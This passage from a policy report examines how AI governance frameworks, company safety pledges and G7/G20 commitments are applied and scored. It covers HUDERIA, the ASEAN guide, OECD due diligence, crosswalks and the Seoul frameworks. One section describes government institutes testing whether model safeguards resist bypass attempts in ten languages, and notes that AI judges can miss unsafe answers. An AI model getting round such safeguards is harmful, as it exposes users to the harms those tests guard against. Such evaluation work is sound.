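Ukraine has gone furthest with HUDERIA. Its digital ministry began piloting the methodology in September 2024, two months before the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted it. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes how companies applied HUDERIA to products including a video analytics platform, a fitness app and a tool that fills in doctors' reports. Each company had a mentor with legal expertise. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to its AI Sandbox, a programme in which companies test their products with expert support.

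This counts as uptake because a ministry made the method part of a standing programme. The evidence that the method had an effect is weaker. Leslie and Klymchuk call the assessments a catalyst for better products but don't describe a product that changed. They also had reasons to present the pilot favourably, since Leslie's university helped to develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government.

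The participants' requests, which are more informative than the praise, were for basic training in human rights, a way to check compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how to rate the severity of a harm. If companies with legal mentors found severity hard to judge, a benefits agency working alone will find it harder.

The Council of Europe is now training potential users. In November 2026, teams from 20 local and regional authorities attended its first HUDERIA academy for local government, the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities (2026) reports. The organisers planned to try the method on one local use of AI and to form a group of 30 to 40 specialists who would lead on AI in their administrations, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities*. Attendance shows interest, but a better measure of the training would be how many of the 20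 authorities complete an assessment of a real system in the next year, and how many change or cancel a purchase as a result.

### The ASEAN guide

In February 2024, the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop or use AI outside the military. It draws heavily on Singapore's earlier framework for companies. The guide sets out seven general principles and then covers four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, the operation of AI systems, and communication with the people they affect.

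The part on human involvement is the most useful for the benefits agency. Organisations choose one of three arrangements according to how likely and how severe the harm would be:

- **Human in the loop:** a person makes each decision, with the system's help.
- **Human over the loop:** a person supervises the system and steps in when something goes wrong.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system decides without a person.

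The agency could let the system sort incoming letters by itself, have staff supervise it while it approves simple claims, and require an officer to decide every refusal. This would save the two overworked officers from reviewing cases where little can go wrong.

The guide's weakness is that each organisation judges its own risks. An agency that considers wrongful refusals unlikely can justify light supervision without outside agreement. The guide includes a risk assessment template, so organisations that use it at least have to write down their reasoning.

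In January 2025 the ministers endorsed a supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It covers six groups of risks, including false answers, deepfakes, breaches of privacy and copyright, and embedded bias. Its recommendations are mostly for governments, on matters such as incident reporting, testing and tracing where content came from. The supplement would be relevant if the benefits agency added a chatbot to explain its decisions, because a claimant who gets a false answer about an appeal deadline may lose the right to appeal.

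The guide includes case studies from companies such as Gojek, the Indonesian ride-hailing firm. These are helpful examples, but they describe what the companies did before the guide existed, so they don't show that anyone has used it. Ministers can endorse the guide and people can download it without any institution following it. A public tender that required suppliers to follow the guide would be much better evidence of its use.

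Member states can also go further, as Vietnam did when it passed a binding AI law in December 2025. ASEAN has used a similar format in cyber security, where it drew up a checklist to help governments apply the UN's norms.

### The OECD's guidance for companies

HUDERIA and the ASEAN guide can help the benefits agency. Its supplier, as a company, can also use the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means finding out what harm a business may be involved in and dealing with it. The OECD's committees on digital policy and investment approved the guidance in January 2026 (OECD, 2026). According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published it on 19 February, the week of the AI summit in New Delhi.

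The guidance applies two older sets of OECD standards to AI: the guidelines for multinational enterprises and the AI principles of 2019. The OECD gives companies six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into company policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent and reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Help to put the harm right, where appropriate.

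Suppose the supplier discovers, a year after the sale, that its system wrongly flags many people with irregular incomes. The supplier would have to correct the system, check that wrongful flags became rarer, tell the agency, and help find past claimants who lost money. The OECD thinks other frameworks are less thorough on putting harm right and on consulting the people affected.

For each step, the guidance lists related provisions in other frameworks, so a company that already follows one of those frameworks can see what it still has to do. The practical examples are not meant as a complete checklist.

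The guidance is voluntary, but the guidelines behind it come with a complaints procedure. Governments that adhere to the guidelines must set up national contact points, which receive complaints about companies and can offer mediation. A claimants' group can take a complaint about a supplier to one of these offices, although the office can't order the supplier to pay anyone. Neither HUDERIA nor the ASEAN guide has a comparable procedure.

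In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the Australian contact point (AusNCP) calls the OECD guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for a stronger text, calls it useful in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* but criticises it for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

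OECD Watch's objection applies to the second step. A company can follow a good procedure for assessing harms and still miss the ones it never thought of. A supplier could reduce this problem by deciding what to look for from HUDERIA's list of 17 areas of concern, which include privacy, discrimination, health and social security. It could then use the OECD's steps to decide what to do next.

It is much harder to show who follows the OECD's due diligence guidance than to show that the OECD delivered it. Companies that report on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct do so through one OECD framework, which makes their answers easy to find. Under the due diligence guidance, each company communicates its own actions, so an outsider has to look for evidence company by company. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* presents the text as a tool businesses can use to demonstrate that their AI systems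 deserve trust. To demonstrate that, a company would have to publish which harms it found and what it changed, because citing the guidance isn't enough.

### How crosswalks match two frameworks

A supplier that sells to several governments may face all of these texts and others. A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of two frameworks, so a company can reuse work it did for one framework for the other.

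Singapore's digital regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk in October 2023 that maps AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software, to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both frameworks are voluntary. In AI Verify, a company answers questions about its processes, supplies documents as evidence and runs technical tests on its system. NIST's framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under govern, map, measure and manage.

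To make a crosswalk, officials take each clause in one framework and look for a clause in the other that covers the same subject. Human oversight is easy to match because nearly every framework mentions it. The duties are less alike:

| Text | What it involves | If an organisation doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Define, assess and document processes for human oversight | No penalty |
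| AI Verify | Show with evidence that the people involved have the training and information to oversee the system | A gap in the company's own report |
| HUDERIA | Consider whether people can override the system and have the training and authority to do so | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Possible fines |

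Suppose the supplier has a good AI Verify report. With the crosswalk, it can show an American customer that it has documented its oversight processes, as NIST recommends. But it can't use the same documents to prove that a European benefits agency has given its officers the authority to overrule the system, because only the agency can give them that authority.

Transparency causes similar trouble. In the UN's transcript, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys says that transparency in an ISO standard means being able to explain how a model works, while in the EU's AI Act it means having enough evidence, such as system logs. The Act in fact covers transparency and logs in separate articles. This strengthens Ahmed's argument, because someone who matched the two texts by their headings would miss the logs.

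Infosys had tried to solve the problem with an AI model that mapped one framework onto another. Ahmed said the model gave a reasonable high-level match, but that a company has to match individual controls, which are two or three levels further down. A control is a specific action, such as "keep the logs for six months", and can't partly match another.

Crosswalks can also hide differences in scope. At a June 2025 panel, the European Commission's Juha Heikkilä estimated that the EU's AI Act leaves 80% or even 85% of AI systems unaffected, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), while NIST's framework is for any AI system. A crosswalk may therefore match two clauses on oversight that apply to very different sets of products.

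Japan, working mainly with Singapore, is mapping the Hiroshima framework against ASEAN's framework for advanced models. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the Geneva session that officials had found some gaps but far more in common. He attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences.

This is encouraging, but the number of matches is a poor measure of compatibility. Two frameworks could agree on 38 of 40 points and differ only on whether they require independent testing and whether anyone is liable for harm. A company would care more about those two points than the other 38. Iida helped create the Hiroshima process and wants other regions to copy the exercise, so the full table, including its gaps, would be more useful than the summary.

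At the same session, an official from the UN's intellectual property agency compared interoperability to the adapters that let travellers use foreign sockets. The comparison also fits in a way the official may not have intended, because a simple adapter doesn't change the voltage, just as a crosswalk between two texts doesn't change what either requires.

The Costa Rican co-chair's more ambitious plan was for governments to agree, before the 2027 Dialogue, on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate AI in many languages. Later they would recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates. This would save companies much more work than a crosswalk, but a regulator can rely on a foreign test only if its own experts would have got roughly the same result.

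### How government institutes test the same models

The international network of government testing institutes has examined that problem by having several members test the same models. It ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and the summer of 2025.

The first was a small trial before the network's opening meeting in San Francisco. Experts from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucinations", where a model adds things that aren't in the text it was given.

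In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes how the institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. Both people and an AI model judged the answers.

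The safeguards worked better in some languages and against some types of harm than others. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on it alone could conclude that a model was safe when the judge had missed unsafe responses. The testers concluded that translations need to fit the local culture, that institutes should test the judge's instructions before using them, and that human reviewers need clearer rules. A literal translation may turn a realistic criminal request into something no native speaker would write, which makes the model's response poor evidence of the danger to real users.

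The third exercise was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber security. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that the institutes were more interested in the test methods than in how the models scored. That was sensible, because small choices by the tester can greatly change an agent's score.

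The number of attempts is a simple example. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 40%. An institute that allows three, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will report

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or about 78%.

Neither institute has made a mistake. The 78% is more relevant to a cyberattack, where a criminal can keep trying, and the 40% to a benefits system that handles each claim once. But a regulator who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the institutes had tested different models.

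The network's July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators should help prevent this confusion. An institute that followed it would report how many attempts it allowed, so others could repeat the test or adjust for the difference. The guidance is narrower than HUDERIA or the OECD's steps, and easier to check, because another institute can rerun the test and compare results.

However, the reports on the network's second and third exercises list participants from only nine of its ten members, with the US missing. The US helped lead the first exercise and is home to most of the companies whose models the institutes would most like to test.

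## AI summit pledges and public reporting by companies

Governments can't test a model that its developer won't share, so they have also asked companies for promises at AI summits. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the summit, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Almost six months later, three of the four had not given Britain's testing institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

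### How a declaration becomes a pledge

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two very different kinds of text. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), available on the Australian government's website, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI. Nobody could show that a government had broken this promise, because it specifies no action or deadline.

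Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, explaining how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone with the list of signatories could check at the deadline which companies had published one.

Most of the other promises in the commitments are harder to check. For example, the companies also agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to invest in cybersecurity. A company could claim to have kept both promises after attending one meeting about sharing information and buying one security product.

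### What the Seoul companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, contains eight commitments, most of which concern how a company manages severe risks. The company commits to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, test whether its models are getting close to them, and explain how it will keep risks below them. It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below the thresholds. The remaining commitments are about assigning staff and resources, telling the public what the company has done, and explaining how outsiders take part.

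Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help an amateur shut down a power grid. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company adds safeguards and tests again. If the safeguards fail, the company has promised not to release the model.

The text gives companies some ways to avoid its commitments. It covers only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that little of it applies. Companies can withhold sensitive commercial information. They can also change their approach, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

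### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported, three days before the deadline, which ITU gives as 10 February. According to the latest complete count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what the other eight had done.

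| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A different document | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Accepting both documents would make the count 14 of 20 companies.

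The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a partial update, grading nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other six companies without a framework.

The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. METR's earlier list, on which xAI's framework is still a draft, already has the same 12 companies as the December count. Publication was therefore concentrated around the deadline, and no other signatory published a framework during the rest of the year. The EU's AI Act is an alternative explanation, because its rules for the largest models were due to take effect that August.

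Not all 12 frameworks resulted from the Seoul pledge. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and six of the 12 companies had published policy outlines before the Bletchley summit. The other six (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) are the most likely to have written theirs because of the pledge.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge has published a framework. But 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these closely resemble the Seoul text, including its promises on transparency and testing for severe threats. The Seoul pledge may therefore have influenced companies that never signed it. There is less evidence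 that the commitments have changed what companies do, since a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

### Publishing a framework and following it

A published framework can still fall short of what the company promised to put in it. METR recorded which elements each of the 12 frameworks contained in December 2025, and readers can compare these records with the Seoul text.

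| What the company had published | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 |
| The same, with conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| The same, with conditions for halting development too | 6 |

On a strict reading, then, six companies had written down what all 20 had promised: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

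The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have since criticized four of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) for weakening or dropping their promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. This is a serious argument, since a pause by the most careful developer might only put a less careful one ahead. But any company could make it, and having 20 companies sign one text was supposed to reduce this problem. It helped very little, because eight of them hadn't published a document, and a company that kept its promise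 had no reason to expect the others to keep theirs.

Anthropic published its revision, as the Seoul text requires, so outsiders could see what had changed and object. They couldn't have done that if the company had kept the old wording and quietly ignored it.

It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Outsiders can see when a company released a model and may be able to read its test results, but they usually can't see whether the tests came before the decision to release or whether anyone overruled the safety staff. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These entries rely partly on the companies' survey answers, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify company claims.

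Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Microsoft rates a model's risk as "high" if, among other things, it would give an expert "meaningful uplift" in creating a new kind of weapon. Microsoft defends such qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. That's reasonable, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show meaningful uplift. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many drawn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural for such a new field. More worryingly, they found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

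The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information on threats and vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved. Even if the announcement is accurate, outsiders cannot use it to judge whether any one company kept its pledge.

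The institute's grades also need some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got the lowest overall score, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. This may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, since Meta had also released open models and still published one.

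### How researchers scored the White House commitments

The most detailed check on company promises covers the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These were national pledges, not the product of an international forum, but they are relevant to Seoul because the Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that matches the eight commitments one by one and in the same order.

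In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They divided the commitment to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

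Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, which made 480 decisions. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two agreed on 363 decisions, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the evidence cut-off of 31 December 2024. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight in the second group.

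Results varied just as much between commitments. The average score was 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero, and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US testing institute access to their models.

The highest average score, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways to show that AI made an image or a recording. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce images or audio, and they often got the points because they had nothing to label, which raised the average. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment. The commitment accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company with nothing to label could gain 13 percentage points in its overall score.

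The researchers also awarded some points generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. This distinction matters most for security, where a company may protect its model weights very well but not say how, because the details could help a thief. But for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues see this as the main flaw in the design and suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge on what they did for each commitment.

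They would also have companies explain what they changed because of the pledge. The scores can't show this, because a company that had tested its models for years before 2023 got the same point as one that started the week after it signed.

### The G7's code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 has a reporting system of the kind Wang and colleagues recommend. Its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, on subjects such as managing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. Companies signed the Seoul commitments but not the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains that the G7 instead asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was applying it.

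The OECD turned the 11 actions into a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it in 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the policy research group CAIDP. The OECD launched it in February 2025, and the first 17 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Japanese company NEC, published their answers that April. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

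Because the companies all answer the same questions, readers can compare their answers. They can easily see, for example, if one company names the outside groups that tested its latest model and another writes only that it values external testing. A journalist would struggle to find that difference in the companies' blog posts. Later reports from the same company could also show whether its practices had changed.

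However, readers are comparing companies' own accounts of themselves. The framework doesn't include an audit, so a well-written report can make a company look safer than one with better engineering. The framework also doesn't produce a compliance score.

Companies can also choose not to report. Of the nine that the Future of Life Institute grades, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted a report by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, though all three are based in G7 countries. Neither had the three Chinese companies, which are based outside the G7. No company signed the code, so those that don't report haven't broken a promise, but the reports then leave out companies that may have the most to explain.

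On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a shorter version of the questionnaire, which it says is meant to make it easier for small and medium-sized companies to take part (OECD, 2026). The OECD accepts reports at any time, and its next review will include those that arrived by 1 September 2026. The shorter version should bring in more reports, but it is very unlikely that Meta and xAI stayed away because they lacked the staff to complete the questionnaire. The number of reports will therefore be a poor measure of the new version's success. A first report from one of the large developers that have never submitted one would be a better sign of progress.

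### New Delhi's Trusted AI Commons

One output of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools. It could help a regulator who needs a way to test a system, but it requires much less of companies than the Seoul commitments because it sets no obligations or deadlines for any particular company. The visible follow-up is modest. The OECD lists a contribution to the commons among its planned work, along with a call for more open-source tools for its own catalogue.

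### From pledge to law

California, New York and the EU have all since given companies legal duties that resemble the Seoul pledge.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish one | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Companies that use the code write one and apply it |
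| Thresholds | Set by the company | Set by the company | Company explains how it tests for catastrophic risk | Set by the company, but must be measurable |
| If a company does nothing | Bad publicity | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Action by the European Commission |

The EU's code is voluntary. A company can sign it as a way to comply with the AI Act or show compliance in another way. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, declined to sign the code.

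Zhang and colleagues write that the companies' frameworks "informed binding regulation" in the EU, California and New York. The timing fits, since the EU's code and the two state laws all date from between July and December 2025, after most of the frameworks had appeared. The content fits too, since the passages METR compares from the frameworks, the code and the California law repeat the unusual idea that a developer decides in advance which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker treats the frameworks that the code calls for as the same thing companies had been writing under other names.

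The idea could also have reached the EU's safety chapter through feedback from companies. The drafters revised the chapter over several rounds, with comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that already had frameworks could tell the drafters what was practical, and had an interest in rules that matched their existing practices.

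Lawmakers probably built on the companies' frameworks, but the evidence that the Seoul summit influenced them is weaker. Anthropic and METR had worked out the basic design by September 2023, so a California legislator could have copied it from Anthropic's website even without the summit. Similarities between the laws and the Seoul commitments therefore don't show that lawmakers drew on the commitments. A committee report or a drafter's account that named them would be much stronger evidence. The summit probably helped spread the practice from a few companies to a dozen. A law is easier to pass when it requires what most large developers already do, and those developers can't as easily call it impossible.

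The laws go further than the pledge in two ways. California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks, so a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, but the legal duty applies regardless of its policy.

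The laws still let companies choose their own thresholds, and a company can make its framework easier to follow by promising less. In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

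## How pledges made at G7, G20 and nuclear security summits have been scored

Nobody can fine a government for ignoring its leader's summit pledges, the way California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework. The closest thing to a penalty is a bad score. Research groups at the University of Toronto have scored the G7's pledges every year since 1996 and the G20's since 2008. The groups are networks of scholars, students and professionals, and volunteers write the G7 reports.

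### From a summit text to a score

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) describes the method. Analysts first identify the commitments in the leaders' texts. A commitment is a specific, measurable promise of future action that the leaders made together. "Pledge" and "agree" normally signal a commitment, while "welcome" and "urge" normally don't.

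A summit can produce hundreds of commitments, so the analysts score only some of them. G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and the analysts scored 20 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). They choose mainly for importance and a spread of subjects, but also consider whether governments can make progress within a year and whether reliable information exists. The last two criteria are practical, but they probably raise the scores, because the promises that are hardest to finish or check are less likely to be chosen.

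For each chosen commitment, someone writes down what would earn each score. Analysts then search public sources for what each member did between that summit and the next, and give it one of three scores:

- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for failure, or for action against the commitment

If scorers search everywhere and find no evidence of action, the member gets −1, so a government that acts without publicizing it can get the same score as one that does nothing.

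The members' scores are averaged to give *s*, which lies between −1 and +1. To turn it into a percentage *P*, the researchers use this formula:

P = 50 × (s + 1)

An average of 0 becomes 50%, and an average of +0.5 becomes 75%. A score of 50% can mean that every member complied partly, or that half complied fully and half did nothing, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that governments kept 80% of their promises.

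*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) puts the G7's average score over all years and subjects at 78%. John Kirton directs the research groups that do the scoring. *AI for Global Governance* (Rapson and Kirton 2024) puts the share of G7 commitments that members have fully met at only 62%. If both figures describe roughly the same assessments, about 32% earned a 0 and 6% earned a −1. The average score would then be 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56, which converts to 50 × (1 + 0.56) = 78%.

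### One AI pledge, with invented scores

Suppose G7 leaders promise that within a year each member will require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority. The researchers score eight members, the seven countries and the European Union. A member earns +1 if it has a rule in force, 0 if it has only a draft law, and −1 if it does nothing or blocks such rules.

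| Member | What it did | Score | Share of the G7's advanced AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocked a reporting rule | −1 | 80% |
| B | Published a draft law | 0 | 4% |
| C to H | Had a rule in force | +1 each | 16% in total |

The scores add up to 5, so the average is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625, which the formula converts to 81%. This score looks like a success even though four out of five developers don't have to report anything.

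Weighting each member's score by its share of developers gives an average of 0.16 + 0 − 0.80 = −0.64, which converts to 18%. Both calculations are correct, but the 81% describes how governments behaved, while the 18% is closer to what someone worried about AI incidents would want to know.

At Kananaskis, G7 leaders promised to explore all options to maximise pressure on Russia, including financial sanctions. In Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's table, the United States scores −1, Japan 0 and the other six members +1. The commitment therefore scored 81% overall, even though the member with the most financial power got the lowest possible score.

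The Global Governance Program is aware of the problem and suggests multiplying each member's score by the size of its economy to estimate a summit's potential impact. Weighting by the 2019 GDP figures in its manual, and leaving out the EU to avoid counting France, Germany and Italy twice, lowers the score for the Russia commitment from 81% to about 40%. GDP is only a rough measure of a member's power over sanctions, and it would be a worse measure of its power over AI. A better weight for an AI pledge might be the number of developers a government regulates, or the computing power on its territory.

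### Results for the G7, the G20 and AI

The Kananaskis commitments averaged 80%, lower than those of any of the four previous G7 summits, which scored between 90% and 96%. The European Union scored highest, at 95%, and Japan lowest, at 65%.

G20 scores are generally lower. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives members an average score of 70% on 13 of the summit's 174 commitments. The EU and Brazil, the host, each scored 92%, while the United States scored 27%.

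On digital subjects most of the scores are above average, and on AI they look excellent:

| Commitments | Number scored | Average |
|---|---|---|
| G7, AI, 2018–2023 summits | 4 | 92% |
| G7, AI, 2025 summit | 2 | 88% |
| G7, all digital subjects, 2025 summit | 6 | 91% |
| G7, all digital subjects, all years | 22 | 74% |
| G20, digital platforms, 2024 summit | 1 | 79% |
| G20, all digital subjects, since 2008 | 19 | 75% |

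Kirton concludes from the 92% score that what G7 leaders promise together on AI, "their governments then do back home". But the researchers had scored only four of the 57 AI commitments that G7 leaders made between 2018 and 2024, or about 7%, which is far too few to support that conclusion.

The scored commitments were also fairly undemanding. In 2019, leaders promised to continue to explore ways to advance their work on AI, and every member complied. In 2021, they aimed to rally partners around an open and "human centric" approach. The 2018 commitment on retraining workers was probably the most demanding, and it got the lowest score of the four, 75%.

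Both AI commitments scored in 2025 were about using more AI. One was to sustain investment in programmes that help smaller companies adopt it, and the other was to use it in energy systems and supply chains. Neither was about making AI safer, so the 88% is no evidence that the G7 keeps promises on AI risk. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit dealt with risks. Leaders made about twice as many AI commitments at Kananaskis, but eight dealt with risks.

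The longer digital record has similar gaps. Scott reports in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* that G7 summits have produced 332 commitments on AI, quantum technology and other digital subjects, of which the researchers have scored 22. Scott gives an average score of 74%, a lowest year of 72% and several years above 90%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they can all be true only if nearly all the scored commitments came from the weakest years.

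### What goes with higher compliance

The researchers have thousands of scores from three decades and can check which kinds of commitment governments tend to keep. If a few drafting choices made governments more likely to keep their commitments, summit hosts could easily adopt those choices.

In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 compliance scores covering 277 commitments made at G20 summits between 2008 and 2018. They used a regression to estimate how compliance differed with each feature of a commitment, holding constant its other features, the year and members' GDP.

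| Feature of the commitment | Difference in compliance |
|---|---|
| Strongly binding wording, such as "pledge" | +12.3 points |
| G20 ministers met on the same subject | +4.4 points |
| Mentions developing countries | −9.5 points |
| Contains a specific date | −15.1 points |

Rapson and Kirton later repeated the exercise with 7,940 G20 scores and 5,994 G7 scores. For the G20, compliance was 55% higher when ministers met before the summit, 40% lower when a commitment included a date, and 55% lower when it included a sum of money. These percentages almost certainly refer to odds, because some of the paper's other effects are larger than 100% and would push a probability above 1. Members fully meet 54% of G20 commitments, so the odds are 0.54 ÷ 0.46 = 1.17. Cutting those odds by 40% gives 0.70, or about a 41% probability of full compliance for commitments with a date. The same calculation gives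 about 35% for commitments with a sum of money.

Compliance scores are not a good reason for hosts to leave dates and sums of money out of commitments. A vague commitment is easier to comply with and easier to score generously, while a government that promised $2 billion by March and paid $1 billion has plainly fallen short. Kirton and Rapson accept that leaders may want deadlines anyway. If a host drafted commitments to get the highest possible score, they would have firm verbs but contain very little that anyone could check.

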